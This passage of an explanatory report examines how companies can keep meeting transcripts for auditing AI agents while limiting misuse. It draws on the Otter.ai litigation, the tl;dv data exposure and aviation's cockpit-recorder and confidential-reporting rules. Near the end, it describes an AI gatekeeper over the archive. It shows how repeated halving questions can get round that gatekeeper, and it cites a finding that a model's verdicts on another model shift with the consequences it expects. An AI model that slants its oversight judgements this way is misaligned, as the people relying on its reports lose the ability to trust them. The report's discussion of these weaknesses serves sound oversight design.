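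The case against Otter is the furthest advanced. The plaintiffs say Otter recorded people without their consent and used the recordings for its own purposes. Otter says it only provides a service to the meeting's host. *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (MLex, 2026) reports that in August Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping, privacy and voiceprint claims continue. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower ones but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that several plaintiffs had failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy.

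The judge in the Otter case decided only that the allegations, if true, could support the claim, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. Clifford Chance overstates this as a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper. No later ruling seems to have appeared by early December. A similar suit over Google's use of Gemini in its email, chat and meeting software failed in July, according to Bleicher and Landis, because the plaintiffs couldn't identify any personal information that the model had read. People who don't know what a vendor did with their words will often have this problem. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

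Vendors can also lose control of the data. In the summer of 2026, the security researcher bobdahacker reported in *tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)* that any user of the notetaker tl;dv could see records of other customers' meetings. The 181,874 exposed records belonged to 84,312 users and included organisers' email addresses and links to calls in progress. The researcher used these links to join two live calls, one of them a Malaysian education ministry meeting with more than 157 participants.

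tl;dv replied that the flaw exposed no private recordings or transcripts, and that whoever ran those calls had let the stranger in. The researcher's account also describes the content of meetings as private by default, though more than 1,000 of the 27,334 meetings checked were set to public. The two disagree about timing. The researcher says he reported the flaw in January and that it was still open in July, while the company says it fixed the first flaw months earlier and closed a second, related one within a day of learning about it. It admits that it should have kept him informed.

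A list of meetings, even without transcripts, can be dangerous for someone who is thinking of reporting her employer. If a manager saw that the accountant had spoken to an employment lawyer on Thursday, he would have good reason to suspect that she was considering a report.

A company can keep the transcripts on its own servers, but then it has to secure them itself. *CVE-2026-25058*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Vexa, an open-source transcription tool that companies can run themselves. Versions before an April 2026 update would return the transcript of any meeting without checking who was requesting it.

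## Rules that keep the audit use and limit other uses

A company that keeps its transcripts secure still has to decide who may search them and how they may use the results. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1966, when aircraft began carrying cockpit voice recorders. Its rules are the best-developed example of keeping recorded speech for investigators while limiting other uses.

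### Who may listen to a cockpit

An airliner's flight data recorder stores what the aircraft did, much as an agent log stores an agent's actions. The cockpit voice recorder captures radio calls, warning sounds and the pilots' conversation. Investigators use the speech to work out why the crew acted as it did, for example whether the pilots were tired, distracted or mistaken about where they were.

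The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates accidents in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars it from releasing cockpit audio to the public. The NTSB publishes only the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or once most of the other factual reports are available, so people read the pilots' words alongside the other evidence. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) warns that employees who release this material without permission can face discipline.

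The U.S. Code also normally bars the parties to a lawsuit from demanding the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript. A judge may release this material only after reviewing it in private and finding that the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial and that the extra material is necessary for one. The judge must then restrict its use to that case, and any part that becomes evidence stays under seal.

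The U.S. law *Public Law 118–63* (2024) barred airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, from using cockpit recordings to discipline or fine crew members or to act against their licences. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, *S 3048* (2010), would have let airlines use the recordings to dismiss pilots who endangered passengers and to monitor an individual pilot's judgement. According to Safety+Health's *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*, the pilots' union ALPA warned of a "chilling effect" if managers judged conversations out of context. The bill never became law, and ALPA (2024) lists the 2024 ban on discipline among its victories.

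### Why regulators wanted 25 hours

The first recorders kept 30 minutes of sound and later ones two hours, recording over the oldest part as they went. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. The plane came down to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before it climbed away. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had recorded over the crew's conversation. Investigators still found several safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of what the pilots thought they were looking at.

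The NTSB has since lost the audio in 14 other investigations, including the one into the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) therefore requires 25-hour recorders on new aircraft. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* gives existing airliners until 16 May 2030 to comply. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. Office transcripts cost even less to store, so in both settings only rules limit how much speech an employer keeps.

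Privacy came up in 37 of the comments on the proposal. Some pilots feared leaks, and others pointed out that a longer recording would also expose earlier, unrelated flights to scrutiny. Four individuals and the Teamsters union predicted that crews would censor themselves, which could cause accidents because pilots catch each other's mistakes by talking freely. Nobody seems to have measured whether crews with 25-hour recorders talk less.

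The FAA replied that the safety benefit outweighs the privacy concerns, and that its own rules already stop it from using the recordings to punish pilots. It added that it has no power over what operators do with recordings they hold. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 law, which gives the FAA until May 2027 to issue a rule reserving the recordings for accident, incident and criminal investigations. The section of the law that bans discipline names no penalty for airlines that break the ban, although it does mention penalties for deliberately erasing a recording after a serious event, so it isn't clear who would enforce the ban. Pilots also have no protection against prosecutors using the recordings.

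### Confidential reports and limited immunity

A recording helps only if somebody knows there is something to investigate. Aviation also has a way for people to report problems that would otherwise go unnoticed.

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain because the crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the reporting system that followed in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report incidents, and an analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 hazard alerts.

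AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that NASA runs the system because the FAA recognised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them. The FAA also generally waives the fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

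Denmark went further in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes a law that made reporting compulsory, gave reporters strict immunity and made it an offence to reveal who they were.

#### Whether people report more

The available evidence suggests that they do. A paper published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, found that Danish reporting had clearly improved after two years. PSQH, a magazine about patient safety, says that reports rose hugely in every system that switched to confidentiality. Reporting fell dramatically or stopped where contributors faced exposure, for example through court proceedings. The evidence is more convincing because reports fell when protection was threatened, as well as rising when it was in place.

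These are still before-and-after comparisons. Denmark introduced compulsory reporting, immunity and secrecy together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. The ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports to a charter and business aviation programme fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The ACSF suggests that members may have been flying more safely, but also that fewer people may have been taking part. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

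A similar scheme could suit AI agents, because thousands of companies may use the same model. If an agent pays one company's supplier twice, agents using the same model may be making the same mistake at other companies. An accountant who noticed the error could report it without her manager learning that she had. No one has tested whether office staff would use such a scheme.

### Limits on searching the archive

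A company can copy much of this, although its own policy can't stop a court from ordering it to hand over transcripts. A German works council could make the limits binding as a condition of its agreement. Barry warns in *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* that a company in Germany or France could break the rules by deploying AI transcription without consulting its works council, even before it records a meeting. Nobody seems to have tested any of the limits below on a transcript archive that agents read.

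**The company could allow searches only after a defined agent incident**, such as a disputed payment. This would stop managers from browsing for complaints about themselves, but it would also stop auditors from spotting a problem with an agent before anything had visibly gone wrong. The rule is easy to exploit if almost anything counts as an incident. If an agent makes 2,000 payments a month and 0.5 per cent of them have some small fault, a curious manager would have ten excuses to search each month. A permitted search should therefore cover only the people involved in the incident and the days around it, which also answers the pilots' worry about unrelated flights.

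Requiring a second approval for transcript searches, from someone independent of management such as a works council member or outside auditor, makes it harder to search under a pretext. It also slows investigations, and evidence could be missed if a search is wrongly refused. A clerk who wants a transcript searched to clear her name shouldn't need permission from the manager whose account she disputes, so the independent person should be able to approve a search alone. Management could get around the rule by appointing someone compliant or declaring every search urgent. A firm of ten people may have nobody independent enough to ask.

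**The system should log every search.** The log would list who searched, when, for what stated reason, and which passages they opened. It would make snooping riskier, though not impossible, and would add almost no work to an audit. Staff representatives should read the log instead of managers, who could use it to spot an employee gathering evidence for a complaint. Exports should count as searches, and the log should name the person behind each automated query. Otherwise, a manager could avoid the log by exporting a month of transcripts to read later, or by having an automated assistant do the searching.

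These rules control access, but a manager who makes a permitted search may still come across a remark he can use against someone. Aviation's ban on discipline addresses this problem. A company could similarly promise not to punish anyone for remarks unrelated to the incident, or for an honest mistake that contributed to it. The promise would exclude deliberate wrongdoing, as the FAA's immunity does. An audit could still establish who was responsible, but the company would sometimes have to accept that nobody gets punished. A determined manager could get around the promise by finding the same fact in an email and citing that instead, though the search log would show which he opened first.

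### How long to keep the text

Deleting transcripts quickly limits fishing through old conversations, but an auditor may need them after they have gone. Suppose, as an invented example, that payment problems come to light after 45 days on average and are equally likely to surface on any day. If the company deletes transcripts after R days, the share of problems that surface in time is:

share = 1 − e^(−R/45)

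This gives 49 per cent for 30 days, 86 per cent for 90 days and 98 per cent for 180 days. Keeping speech for 180 days instead of 90 doubles the amount stored but adds only 12 percentage points. A company could estimate its own delay from past disputes instead of accepting the supplier's setting. According to Barry, Slack stores paying customers' data indefinitely unless an administrator chooses otherwise.

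Short retention works only if somebody can stop the deletion after an incident. A manager with something to hide could stall a complaint until the transcript is deleted, so any employee should be able to have a transcript preserved. The company also can't promise to delete everything else on time. Foley & Lardner's *How Legal and Compliance Can Shape Governance, Retention, and Risk Mitigation* notes that lawsuits and regulatory investigations can force it to keep transcripts for years.

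Another protection is to delay access to transcripts. The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after five years, but even a 90-day delay would stop an angry manager from searching a meeting the same afternoon. Exempting incident investigators from the delay would preserve most of the transcripts' value for audits. If transcripts were also deleted after 90 days, nobody would read one unless there was an incident, which may be the best version of both rules. But the delay would have to cover summaries and AI assistants too, or the manager could simply ask an assistant what people said. That would remove most of the convenience that leads companies to buy the software.

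### The same rules for executives

A cockpit microphone usually sits between the two pilots, so the captain can't be left out of the recording. Exemptions are much easier to make in an office. Foley & Lardner advise companies to prohibit recording when lawyers are present and during personnel investigations, internal audits and sensitive strategic discussions. This is reasonable legal advice, but senior executives spend far more time in such meetings than clerks do, so following it strictly would produce an archive of mostly junior people's speech.

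The company would limit that imbalance by applying the same exemptions to everyone and logging who claimed each one and why. Auditors would gain evidence, but the company would risk exposing more legal advice and business secrets. Executives could still talk in private offices or by phone. The aviation model doesn't fully solve this problem either, because the cockpit recorder captures the pilots but not a conversation at headquarters in which someone pressed them to fly.

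The law firm also recommends that a person review each transcript before it circulates, removing informal comments and adjusting the tone. That may save colleagues some embarrassment, but it is also likely to remove a clerk's early doubt about an agent, because such doubts are often informal comments. A company that wants evidence should keep the unedited version under restricted access.

### Three designs for the same payment

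These rules matter less if the company records less. For the $48,000 payment, it could have transcribed everything, recorded only the meetings in which people instruct agents, or recorded no conversations and required a signed approval for each consequential action. All three designs assume a good agent log. The last row of the table assumes 50 employees who each spend 542 hours a year in meetings, and a one-hour weekly instruction meeting for five people.

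| Evidence | Full transcription | Instruction meetings only | Signed approvals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager's approval | Perhaps, if she gave it clearly in a meeting | Perhaps, if she gave it in that meeting | Yes, for this supplier and amount |
| Managing director's pressure on her | Perhaps, if his meetings aren't exempt | Only if he attended | No |
| Junior accountant's warning | Perhaps, if the search finds it | Only if she attended and spoke up | Only if the form has a place for objections |
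| Decision to ignore duplicate payments | Perhaps | Unlikely, as nobody gives a new instruction | No |
| A private phone call | No | No | No |
| Speech recorded in a year | 27,100 person-hours | 240 person-hours | None |

Full transcription is the only design that could reveal something nobody thought to record, such as the managing director's remark in an unrelated meeting. But nearly every entry in its column is "perhaps", and almost none of the 27,100 person-hours of speech it captures concerns agents.

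Recording only instruction meetings cuts that by more than 99 per cent and keeps the conversations in which people set an agent's goals and permissions. But it is hard to decide which meetings qualify. If the finance manager complained about the backlog in an ordinary Monday meeting and the clerk passed the complaint on to the agent, there would be no recording. Software is also making instruction meetings harder to distinguish from others. Barry describes a version of Slack's assistant, announced in March 2026, that listens to calls through the desktop app, picks out decisions and updates sales records. When such a tool is on, people can instruct an agent in any sales call, so this design becomes full transcription. People could also settle the matter beforehand and then hold a short, tidy meeting for the recorder. An executive quoted in the article says workers already drop keywords into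 conversation so that they will appear in AI summaries.

With signed approvals, the agent prepares the payment and the finance manager sees the supplier, bank account and amount. She signs with a digital key that only she controls, and the payment tool won't work without her signature. This fails if she lends the key to the clerk, or if the company asks for so many signatures that she stops reading the requests. At one minute each, 400 requests would take her six hours and 40 minutes. Requiring signatures only above a set amount reduces the load, if the system adds up payments that have been split to stay below it.

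Signed approvals look like the best place for most companies to start. They don't capture pressure or warnings, but a company can partly make up for that by letting staff put payments on hold and offering a confidential channel outside management for those afraid to do so. Recording the few meetings in which people change an agent's permissions would add useful evidence at a modest cost. This ranking rests on one worked example, and a company where most harm comes from executives' spoken pressure might reasonably choose to record its executives instead.

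### An AI system as gatekeeper

A company that transcribes everything might hope to keep people out of the archive altogether by having an AI system read the transcripts and answer only questions about agents. The system would tell an auditor whether anyone approved the $48,000 and show the relevant passage, but it would refuse to tell a manager what the accountant had been saying about him. This would prevent casual browsing and let the search cover everybody's meetings without any person reading them.

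Some legitimate audit questions are also ones a vindictive manager would ask. For example, "Who has raised doubts about the payment agent?" is a question about an agent, but the answer is a list of its critics. Withholding names helps only a little if the system will answer questions about groups of people. Someone looking for a single critic among 500 employees could ask whether that person is in one half of the workforce, then keep halving the remaining group. Nine yes-or-no answers would be enough, because 2⁹ is 512. The company would have to limit series of related questions as well as individual ones, which would also restrict honest auditors, who often need to ask several.

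People have to go back into the archive to check the system's answers. To check a reported approval, a reviewer can read the passage and listen to the audio if it still exists. To check a report that nobody objected, the reviewer has to search the transcripts again or read a good part of them. A reviewer who checks a sample of 60 answers and finds no mistakes still can't rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate of nearly 5 per cent. The mistakes may also be concentrated in the cases that matter, since Lynch and colleagues found that a model's verdict on another model could change with the consequences it expected.

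AI developers have a similar problem on a larger scale. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight. Methods for checking such oversight are among its priorities, so a company shouldn't assume it can buy a finished solution.

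An AI gatekeeper could still reduce how much of the transcripts people read, if someone independent of management checks it. The check could resemble a judge's private review of cockpit recordings. The auditor would start with the agent log and the approval record, and query the AI system only if those records did not settle the case. An independent reviewer would then read the passages the system selected, along with a random sample of those it did not select from the same people and days, and release only what the case required. The reviewer should also choose which model the company uses and see every question put to it, because managers who can rewrite the system's instructions can decide what counts as a question about agents.
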